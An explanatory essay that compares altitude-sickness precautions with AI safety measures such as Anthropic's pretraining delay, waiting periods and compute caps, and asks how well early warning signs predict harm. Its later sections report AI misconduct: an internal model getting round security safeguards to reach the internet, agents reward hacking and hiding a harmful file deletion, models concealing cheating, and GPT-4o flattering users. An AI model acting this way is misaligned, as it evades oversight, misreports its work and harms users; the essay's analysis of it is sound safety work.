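| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters are good enough | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site |

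*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluators come from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Their presence matters because Anthropic otherwise reports on itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission in his September essay that, however long the company's risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators on site could notice if Anthropic broke its 14-day rule, but they could not enforce it because it is voluntary. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

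Under the proposed law, a government would have the power to decide when a pause was warranted. Johnson writes that Amodei suggested giving this power to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which would need new legislation to use it.

The six-week pretraining delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not started to train, while the release pause covers existing models and has no end date. Johnson mistakenly attaches the six weeks to the release. Anthropic has also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthens its monitoring. Of these measures, this restriction is the closest to a limit on what a finished model may do inside the company.

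Amodei says that no incident prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, so the delay resembles a climber's rest day. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. That delay is more like a climber stopping because of a symptom.

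Some readers doubted that the pause was much of a rest. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a user called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend the same computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another user replies that faking such a public delay would invite an insider to expose it. Archimedes's doubt is hard for outsiders to dismiss, because a company that planned to start pretraining in January could truthfully describe almost any earlier date as the one it gave up.

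None of the four measures limits how much more capable the next model may be. OpenAI's leaders have come closer to proposing such a limit. Lotz reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, in addition to the common limits based on loss. They did not say how to measure its intelligence.

### When the clock starts

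A waiting period needs a starting point, which is harder to define for a model than for a night in camp. A company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and any of them might be good enough to help with research. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's proposal could also let a company introduce ten small improvements, each too slight to count, without ever waiting.

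annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way round both difficulties. The company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the exact weights that would change if anyone altered them. For a set number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, it could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would therefore add up, because the company would always measure from the last level at which it had properly stopped, as climbers do.

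The proposal lets training continue during the wait. annawang argues that banning this would discourage companies from taking out checkpoints to test, and that better methods would accumulate unused. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already doing damage.

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts less than this. According to Parekh, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work from the first day. That exemption makes sense, since the wait is meant to leave time for that work. But somebody has to decide which work counts. For example, a better way to train a model to follow instructions would be useful for safety and would also make a better product.

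### How much time each measure would buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the two waiting periods and the pretraining delay into their model of how AI comes to automate its own development. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. A fourth measure, a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use to make models more capable, comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean also work at the AI Futures Project, and they call their estimate rough.

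| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
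| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | The start of runaway AI progress | About a year |

A waiting period delays later milestones by more than its own length because, although research continues with the previous model, the lag slows the work that produces each new generation.

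A simplified calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures model, gives a feel for this. Suppose that research goes faster in proportion to the capability of the models that researchers may use, and that capability doubles every six months if nobody waits. With a wait of L months, today's research depends on the models of L months ago, and capability grows at a rate g that satisfies:

g = k × e^(−gL)

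Here k is the growth rate without a wait. A two-month wait lengthens the doubling time from 6 months to about 7.3, and a 14-day wait lengthens it to 6.3. If AI sped up research until capability would double every two months without a wait, the same two-month wait would lengthen the doubling time to 3.1 months, an increase of more than half. A fixed wait therefore slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress. This is useful if the fear is that AI research will accelerate itself, and it fits Amodei's description of the wait, quoted by Gould and Bostock, as "a control rod" for the automation loop.

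Häggström's simpler calculation gives a longer delay of 84 days. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop them, and that nothing progresses during each 14-day wait. He considers this estimate generous and is appalled by how small it is. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half as long, mainly because it allows for research continuing during the wait.

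The pretraining delay is the least effective because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during it and apply all the improvements in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect, but even a generous correction would leave that effect far short of six weeks.

These figures measure only lost time, and the delay may have been worth more than two or three days of safety. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move people to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.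 If those people stay in their new jobs, their move could matter more than when pretraining begins.

### How far to trust the estimates

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls that generous, because a law covering only big improvements would have less effect. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for both waits are medians from wide distributions.

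Waiting periods and capped steps also depend on when forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think this will probably happen during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. By then, they expect, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They brought the forecast forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

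The first version of the model used the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete to estimate how far today's AI is from replacing a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this measure had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any length would.

They now prefer to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. If uplift were 1.5, for example, one doubling would bring it to 2, a second to 3 and a third to 5. Uplift is easier to interpret than task length, but the forecast still relies on a short trend continuing to a level nobody has observed.

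Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they don't provide an independent check. Treating the difference between two weeks and 37 days as precise would be a mistake. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a measure that leaves most research running will not slow research much.

### A cap on research computing

The 15% cap does better in these estimates because it reduces the research itself. Larsen and Dean would first have a company log every job on its chips, classify each one as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an outside auditor had verified them. The company would then hold capability research to a fixed share of its computing power. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

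A 15% cap would cut the research computing of the company in this illustration by more than three-quarters. Research computing would return to its old level once the company's total computing power had grown 4.4 times, so the rule slows the climb without setting a maximum altitude. A stricter proposal, made earlier by Lifland and colleagues in August, would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. An auditor would then not need to judge what counts as safety, because few companies would want to hand their best capability research to rivals.

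Under a cruder option in the same August proposals, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An inspector could check that with little more than a list of models and dates, which is much easier than checking a share of computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the longer web version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method would not stop a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something harmless. They think that with further safeguards, auditors could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

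Larsen and Dean published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They expect that a year most likely would not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to spend it working on a more durable agreement.

### Fixed schedules and close rivals

A good ascent rate doesn't help trekkers whose itinerary is faster. Shlim and Gallie's 1992 study of deaths among trekkers in Nepal found that most of those who died of altitude illness were in organised groups, although most trekkers were not. Groups usually have guides and more equipment, but they also keep to a schedule, which is the usual explanation for their higher share of deaths. Somebody who feels ill has to hold up the whole party, arrange to stay behind, or keep quiet and carry on. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because people who join organised groups may differ from those who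 travel alone.

Financial pressure also shortens schedules. Kilimanjaro's national park charges by the day, so operators can sell a quick ascent for less. The seven climbers in Kelly's study who went up in four days were on that kind of trip, and all of them had AMS by 5,300 metres. An operator that adds two nights has to persuade customers to pay more for a benefit they may not notice, which is not getting ill.

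AI companies have larger sums at stake. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. The Straits Times presents the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of investor pressure. But Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their initial price the week before, were up about 8% early on the day he announced the delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors saw the measures as very costly.

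Rivals are probably the bigger problem. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before his essay appeared. The comparison with trekking fails here, because a trekking operator that keeps to a slow schedule protects its own clients whatever its competitors do, while an AI company that waits alone is still exposed to the models of companies that don't wait.

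Amodei answers that good practice spreads. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety measure attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor bargain if Anthropic's own safety standard is "still woefully inadequate". In that case, other companies would copy both the inadequate standard and the hurry.

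### China and the White House Accord

Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. In the model, the longer wait leads to an estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI can do most office work, which would use up much of the lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

Lifland and colleagues argue in their August proposals that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, so they would have weaker models to learn from. They would also have less advanced methods to steal. This seems right, but only while Chinese companies are behind, because they depend less on copying as they catch up.

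For that reason, Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years needs an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety, alongside strict export controls on advanced chips, and he welcomes a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

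Companies mostly welcomed Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September. Parekh recalls that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with it within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his on-site evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could one day verify a waiting period or a cap on computing power. For now, the companies have to admit auditors by the deadline, but they don't have to limit their pace.

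### The case against slowing down

Some people think the greater danger is that AI development will stop and never restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress has two basic causes, the steady improvement of chips and a huge rise in investment. Because investment depends on momentum and investors are easily scared off, wolajacy expects that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in which only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of a well-known book against building superintelligence, and considers it worse never to build it than to run even a moderate risk of extinction.

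This is an argument against a long pause, and it is much weaker against the measures companies have adopted. A 14-day wait is unlikely to end an investment boom. A cap on research computing would leave more chips for serving paying customers, which might please investors, at least until a lack of better models began to hurt sales. The argument is stronger against the pause of many years that Lifland wants. Even then, investors would still have the chips, the published research and the knowledge that AI makes money, so it is unclear why they would never return.

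The case against stopping alone is different, and people who worry a great deal about AI also make it. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does. On those numbers, he writes, stopping alone is a bad bet because it swaps an 80% chance for a 60% one.

His calculation leaves out the possibility that others would follow. If a general halt removed the danger completely, stopping alone would be the better bet if the chance of everyone else stopping was above 50%. If a halt removed only some of the danger, the chance would have to be higher. Häggström supports a campaign for companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness is meant to increase the chance that others stop, but his own case for stopping doesn't depend on that chance.

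A short wait risks much less than a halt. Anthropic loses little of its lead and gets practice at following a rule that it wants governments to impose on everybody. Lifland counts that practice as a benefit, though he wants a longer wait.

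## What early altitude symptoms predict

Waiting periods and step caps apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The rest of the climber's rule is to stop when ill and go down when worse, which works only if symptoms usually appear before the dangerous illnesses and responding to them is worth the lost time. Acute mountain sickness (AMS) comes first in most dangerous cases, but on plausible figures only about one in 50 people who have it become dangerously ill. It is still worth acting on, because resting takes only a day and the dangerous illnesses can kill.

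### The Lake Louise score

AMS has no objective test, so doctors ask people how they feel. Researchers drew up the standard questionnaire, the Lake Louise score, in the early 1990s. Roach, Hackett and colleagues (2018), in *The 2018 Lake Louise Acute Mountain Sickness Score*, set out the current version. People rate four symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe):

- headache
- poor appetite, nausea or vomiting
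- fatigue or weakness
- dizziness or light-headedness

Someone has AMS if, after a recent gain in altitude, their total score is at least 3, including at least 1 for headache. A severe headache alone is therefore enough. Someone with severe nausea and dizziness but no headache does not count as a case in research, although a doctor may still diagnose AMS.

The original score had a fifth item, poor sleep. Roach and colleagues removed it because it was only weakly related to the other symptoms. In one analysis of 292 volunteers, 40% of those with severe headaches had no trouble sleeping. Thin air seems to disturb sleep directly, whether or not a person has AMS.

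The change affects who counts as ill. *The contributions of nocturnal hypoxaemia and sleep disturbances to acute mountain sickness* compares the two versions in the same group of people. On the first night at altitude, 23 more people had AMS under the old version than under the new one. The two versions agreed in 77% of cases that night and 93% by the third. The cut-off also affects who counts as ill. Burtscher and colleagues cite a comparison, using the old version, in which 63% of a group had AMS with a cut-off of 3 points and 49% with a cut-off of 5.

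Roach and colleagues intend the score for researchers and say that doctors, guides and climbers should not use it to diagnose or manage AMS, but people do so anyway. *Altitude Emergencies in the Prehospital Environment* (Wedmore, Papalski and colleagues, 2024), a US military guideline, recommends it for tracking soldiers' symptoms during an expedition, though it notes that the score's designers meant it for research.

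### Other causes of the same symptoms

A trekker at 4,000 metres who is tired, has a headache and doesn't want dinner may have AMS. The same symptoms can also come from walking for seven hours, drinking too little water, catching a virus or going without her usual coffee. Hackett and Shlim list exhaustion, dehydration, migraine, hangovers and carbon monoxide poisoning among the conditions that doctors can confuse with AMS. Wedmore and colleagues add head injuries, emotional stress, and being too hot or too cold.

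People also make the opposite mistake. Luks, in *Altitude Illness*, notes that some skiers with AMS blame a hangover or a virus.

AMS does not cause the runny nose, fever, chills or aching muscles that a virus often does. Symptoms that begin more than three days after arrival, with no further ascent, have another cause. Rapid improvement after descending 300 metres suggests AMS, but the climber has to give up that height to find out. Roach and colleagues recommend waiting at least six hours after arrival before using the score, partly to let the effects of the journey wear off.

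In *The Lake Louise Score*, Moore, MacInnis and colleagues (2020) examined how the older version of the score produces false diagnoses of AMS. They used records from 123 adolescents trekking at low altitude, where a diagnosis of AMS is almost certainly false. Fatigue contributed slightly more to the false diagnoses than poor sleep did. The 2018 revision removed sleep but kept fatigue, which is hard to avoid on a trek.

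Fatigue is hard to drop because nearly everyone with AMS has it. Poudel, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *Ascent rate and the Lake Louise scoring system*, reviewed a year of records from a district hospital in Mustang, Nepal. Of the 105 emergency patients with symptoms of altitude sickness, 74% met the definition of AMS, and 97% of those reported fatigue. One patient had HACE and two had HAPE. These counts probably understate how common HACE and HAPE are, because helicopters took some of the sickest travellers straight to larger hospitals.

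### How long the warning lasts

| Illness | Usual start after a gain in altitude |
|---|---|
| AMS | 2 to 12 hours |
| HAPE | 1 to 4 days, often on the second night |
| HACE | 1 to 5 days |

The times for HAPE and HACE come from Luks, and the detail about the second night comes from Wedmore and colleagues. Sources differ a little. Roach and colleagues say HACE usually starts at 24 to 72 hours, while Wedmore and colleagues say AMS can begin as late as 48 hours after arrival.

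This order suits a rule based on nights in camp. Someone who arrives in the afternoon will usually know by morning whether they have AMS, which is when they have to decide whether to go higher. HACE rarely starts in the first 24 hours, so the climber often has most of a day to respond. HAPE fits the rule less well because it often appears on the second night, when a climber who moves camp every day may already be one camp higher.

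Warning time is also shorter once high-altitude cerebral edema (HACE) has begun. It can progress to death in as little as 12 hours, according to the case report *High-altitude Cerebral Edema and High-altitude Pulmonary Edema Diagnosed in the Desert*.

### How often AMS leads to something worse

Burtscher and colleagues report high-altitude cerebral edema (HACE) in 1% of trekkers in Nepal and in 3.4% of those with acute mountain sickness (AMS). If every case of HACE followed AMS, these two rates would be consistent only if about 29% of the trekkers had AMS. Surveys on the Everest route in the 1970s found AMS in 43% and 53% of trekkers, so the 3.4% may be too high for an ordinary trek.

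Other figures are lower. *Pathophysiology and Therapy of High-Altitude Sickness* says that fewer than 1% of AMS cases turn into HACE. *G Protein‐Coupled Receptor in High‐Altitude Diseases* reports that of 14,050 people who travelled to between 3,500 and 5,000 metres, 51% had AMS and 0.28% had HACE. Even if all the HACE cases started as AMS, only about one in 180 people with AMS developed HACE.

All these rates come from people who could respond to their symptoms, and many of them presumably rested, took medication or went down. Nobody knows how many would have developed HACE if they had all kept climbing, and testing this would be unethical.

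High-altitude cerebral oedema (HACE) usually follows acute mountain sickness (AMS) or high-altitude pulmonary oedema (HAPE). HAPE is less closely tied to AMS than HACE is, and Wedmore and colleagues state that half of HAPE cases occur without AMS or HACE. *Acute high-altitude illness*, a review of risk factors, notes that both HACE and HAPE can occur without typical AMS symptoms beforehand.

### A worked example with 1,000 trekkers

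Suppose 1,000 people trek to a little over 4,000 metres. Of these, 400 get AMS and 10 become gravely ill with HACE or HAPE. Eight of those 10 get AMS first.

| | Became gravely ill | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AMS | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| No AMS | 2 | 598 | 600 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The first two figures are realistic. Luks cites a rate of about 40% for altitude illness, mostly AMS, among people who ascend to 4,340 metres. Adding the rates of HACE and HAPE gives about 8 grave cases per 1,000 among the 14,050 travellers, and about 27 per 1,000 among 1,326 people who went to around 4,000 metres, a group described by Burtscher and colleagues. Both totals count twice anyone who had both illnesses.

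The figure of eight cases following AMS is more of a guess, and is probably slightly too high. HAPE made up roughly six in ten grave cases in both groups. If half of the HAPE cases occurred without AMS and all the HACE cases followed it, AMS would precede seven of the ten.

Three standard measures describe how good a warning AMS is in this example:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of gravely ill people who had AMS first: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%.
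- **Specificity** is the share of people who stayed free of grave illness and had no AMS: 598 ÷ 990 = 60%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of people with AMS who became gravely ill: 8 ÷ 400 = 2%.

Sensitivity is easy to confuse with predictive value. Although AMS precedes most grave illness, very few people with AMS become gravely ill. The predictive value is low mainly because grave illness is rare. A better test with the same 80% sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would still give about 50 false alarms for every eight correct warnings, a predictive value of 14%.

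AMS does predict grave illness to some extent. In the example, a trekker with AMS has a 2% risk of grave illness, which is six times the risk for a trekker without it (0.33%) but only twice the average for the whole group.

Counting only severe AMS as a warning would produce mostly false alarms. In the group of 1,326 people, 23.7% had severe AMS. Even if every case of HACE and HAPE had occurred among them, at most about 11% of them would have developed either condition.

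### Can an oximeter do better?

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Hackett and Shlim note that travellers can buy one for less than $30. It could in principle give a more objective warning than reported symptoms, because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a headache.

*Pulse oximetry for the prediction of acute mountain sickness* (Goves, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven studies, selected from 980, that tested this on real ascents. The studies compared the oxygen saturation of 1,406 healthy lowlanders on the way up with their later Lake Louise scores.

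| People | Highest point | When researchers measured saturation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | 3,952 m | At rest, at 2,610 m and 3,402 m | Averaged 93.1% in people who got AMS and 93.5% in the rest at 2,610 m; 86.2% and 87.6% on arrival at 3,402 m |
| 332 | 5,300 m | At rest and after exercise, at 3,500 m | Only the reading after exercise predicted moderate to severe AMS by itself |
| 86 | 4,559 m | Continuously, including overnight at 3,647 m | A cut-off of 84% predicted severe AMS with 87% sensitivity and 82% specificity |
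| 74 | 5,300 m | At rest and after exercise, at 3,500 m and 4,300 m | At 3,500 m, resting saturation averaged 88% in people who fell ill at 4,300 m and 91% in the rest |
| 47 | 5,400 m | At several stages of the ascent | Saturation predicted symptom scores, but failed as a predictor by itself on a second ascent |
| 44 | 5,372 m | At rest, every morning | Saturation was related to headache but not to AMS |
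| 36 | 6,300 m | At rest and after exercise | Resting saturation at 2,400 m did not predict AMS, but saturation after exercise between 3,000 and 4,300 m did |

Goves and colleagues conclude that low saturation probably does predict AMS, but not well enough to be useful by itself. They couldn't combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed too much in how fast people climbed, how the researchers took the readings and which score they counted as AMS. None of the prediction models properly accounted for ascent rate, one of the most important causes of the illness.

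The main difficulty is that healthy and sick people have similar readings. In the largest study, the two groups' averages on arrival at 3,402 metres differed by 1.4 percentage points, while the standard deviation within each group was more than 4. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who later fell ill would have had a lower reading than a randomly chosen one who stayed healthy about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

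The 84% cut-off looks much better, but its 87% sensitivity means that it identified 13 of the 15 people who became ill. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same people on whom they measured its accuracy, which tends to overstate how accurate a test is. Even if the result is correct, its usefulness depends on how common the illness is. If a quarter of a group were going to get severe AMS, 62% of the people below the cut-off would get it. For an illness that affects 1% of the group, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about fewer than 5% of the people it flagged.

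All seven studies tried to predict AMS, not HACE or HAPE. In the example of 1,000 trekkers, a perfect forecast of AMS would identify the same 400 people earlier, but 392 of them would still not become gravely ill.

Oximeters are more useful for recognising HAPE once it has started. Hackett and Shlim write that saturation in HAPE is commonly 50–70%, at least 10 percentage points below that of healthy people at the same altitude. But at higher altitudes some people without AMS also have readings in that range, such as one of Kelly's trekkers, who had 53% at Everest base camp. A low reading at these altitudes therefore needs checking against how the person looks and feels.

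### When a 2% warning is worth acting on

A warning that is wrong 98% of the time is still worth heeding if a correct one prevents enough harm to justify the disruption from the false alarms.

Let p be the predictive value, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the loss that responding prevents when the alarm is correct, after subtracting the cost of the response. For each person with the symptom, responding brings an average benefit of p × L and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worth responding if:

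p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

L / C > (1 − p) / p

With p at 2%, the right-hand side is 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49, so a trekker should respond to AMS if the loss prevented is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The table of 1,000 trekkers gives the same ratio, with 392 false alarms and eight correct ones.

If a climber responds to early symptoms by spending an extra night in the same camp, a false alarm loses the climber one day. The illness this guards against can kill within hours, and most people would give up far more than 49 days of holiday to avoid it. So the rule is easily worth following, even though the extra night will nearly always prove unnecessary.

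L includes only the harm that the response prevents. If an extra night's rest prevented just half of the grave cases, a grave illness would have to be about 98 times as bad as a false alarm. On the other hand, 2% is probably too low for p, because p should be the risk to a climber who carries on, and the observed rates come from groups in which many people stopped. If 5% of those who kept climbing became gravely ill, the threshold would fall from 49 to 19.

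The time lost to a false alarm also depends on how many people it delays. When one sick trekker holds up a party of ten, all ten lose a day. The loss prevented then has to be worth more than 490 person-days. The delay is still worthwhile if it saves a life, but the nine healthy trekkers lose most of the time and get little of the benefit. A party loses much less by being cautious if it has spare days in its schedule or a guide who can stay behind with one person.

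### Staying put and going down

Descending disrupts a climb more than resting does, so doctors reserve it for more serious signs. For mild AMS, Wedmore and colleagues recommend resting for one or two days at the same altitude and climbing higher only after the symptoms have gone. Burtscher and colleagues say that people with moderate AMS, a score of 6 to 9, can generally stay at the same altitude too, taking painkillers if needed and exercising little or not at all, but should descend if their symptoms persist or get worse. For severe symptoms, or milder ones that don't respond to treatment, Luks recommends descending 500 to 1,000 metres, which often relieves the symptoms quickly.

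The day of rest gives the body time to recover and also makes it easier to tell who is heading for grave illness. Suppose all 400 trekkers with AMS stay put, and after a day 360 feel better and 40 feel worse. If the 40 include all eight who are heading for grave illness, the predictive value of getting worse is 20%. Descent is then worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than four times (0.8 ÷ 0.2) the loss from an unnecessary descent. Sending everyone down at the first headache would have meant 392 unnecessary descents, while waiting a day and sending down only those who feel worse would mean 32.

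These proportions are invented, since nobody seems to have measured how well worsening symptoms predict HACE or HAPE. But most AMS clears up within a day or two, so people still getting worse after a day's rest must be a smaller group at higher risk.

Some signs, including confusion, an unsteady walk and breathlessness at rest, are too serious for a climber to wait a day. A climber who has any of these after a recent ascent may already have HACE or HAPE and should go down immediately, as far as possible. Luks calls an unsteady walk a reliable early warning of HACE. The sign is reliable in that a sober climber at altitude rarely staggers for a harmless reason, but not everyone with HACE staggers. *High-altitude Cerebral Edema and High-altitude Pulmonary Edema Diagnosed in the Desert* puts the share who do at up to 60% of reported cases.

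The diagnostic criteria for HACE also depend on earlier symptoms. In someone who already has AMS, either an unsteady walk or a changed mental state is enough for the diagnosis. In someone without AMS, Wedmore and colleagues require both. Doctors need less additional evidence when someone has AMS because it raises the chance that either sign is due to HACE.

The brain swelling in HACE causes confusion, so people who have it judge their own condition poorly. Early HACE can look like drowsiness or a wish to be left alone. Wedmore and colleagues therefore tell soldiers to watch each other for symptoms.

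Early symptoms are a useful warning only if climbers act on them. *Isolated high-altitude cerebral edema in the Himalayas* describes a young man with no known risk factors who first had symptoms at 4,400 metres and developed high-altitude cerebral edema (HACE) at 4,900 metres. The case report suggests that young people, especially men, may be at higher risk because they tend to keep climbing when they feel ill.

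### Illness without a warning

In the example, two of the ten gravely ill trekkers never had AMS, so following a rule to stop when AMS appears could not have protected them. Lowering the questionnaire's cut-off would catch some people with mild symptoms and cause more false alarms, but it would not help people who feel well.

The two-in-ten figure understates this gap, because HAPE, the illness that often occurs without AMS, causes most deaths from altitude illness. For people who get HAPE without AMS, prevention has to begin before any symptoms appear. A cap on ascent rate still protects them because it applies to everyone, and people with a history of HAPE can take preventive drugs. Wedmore and colleagues also set a lower cap for people at high risk of HAPE, 350 metres a night instead of 500.

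HAPE usually takes a day or two to become severe, and a climber who recognises it early can still go down. But the early cough and breathlessness are easy to mistake for tiredness or poor fitness, and someone who has learnt to watch only for headaches may even be reassured by not having one. A party is more likely to catch HAPE if it also notices when a normally strong walker starts to fall behind.

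## What early warnings from AI systems predict

AI systems show many mild signs of trouble, such as cheating on tests, working around restrictions and annoying their users. But nobody has counted how often such signs lead to serious harm, so we can't yet draw up an AI version of the table of 1,000 trekkers. Developers have also found some problems months after they occurred, and the newest models often identify situations as possible tests.

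### What counts as a symptom

The most studied sign is cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an everyday example. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

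Other possible symptoms are a model working around a restriction, an odd change in its tone, and complaints from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated the damage as negligible or minor in 79% of them, significant in 17% and severe in 3.4%.

The last figure happens to equal one estimate of how often acute mountain sickness (AMS) leads to high-altitude cerebral oedema (HACE), but the two are not comparable. Each complaint describes a single event, and calculating a predictive value would require following the same system after a mild sign to see what happened next. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance.

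A climber can report a headache, but models rarely admit to cheating or mention it in their written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Auditors therefore have to look for cheating, and how much they find depends on their method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of one cybersecurity benchmark. The first found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and the second in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis's own audit, of 22 models, found it in 37.1% of successful attempts.

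### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

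OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a warning from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impressions.

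By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about a day.

The measurements may have failed for the same reason as the training. One of several changes in the update trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. In such trials, OpenAI also looks at users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

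OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch based on impressions like these, even when the numbers look good. That is reasonable, but one case can't show how reliably testers' unease predicts trouble, and OpenAI doesn't say how many updates felt slightly off and then caused none. The unease doesn't have to be right very often to justify a delay, though. As with a climber's headache, a one-in-ten chance of being right would be enough if the harm were more than nine times as bad as a needless delay.

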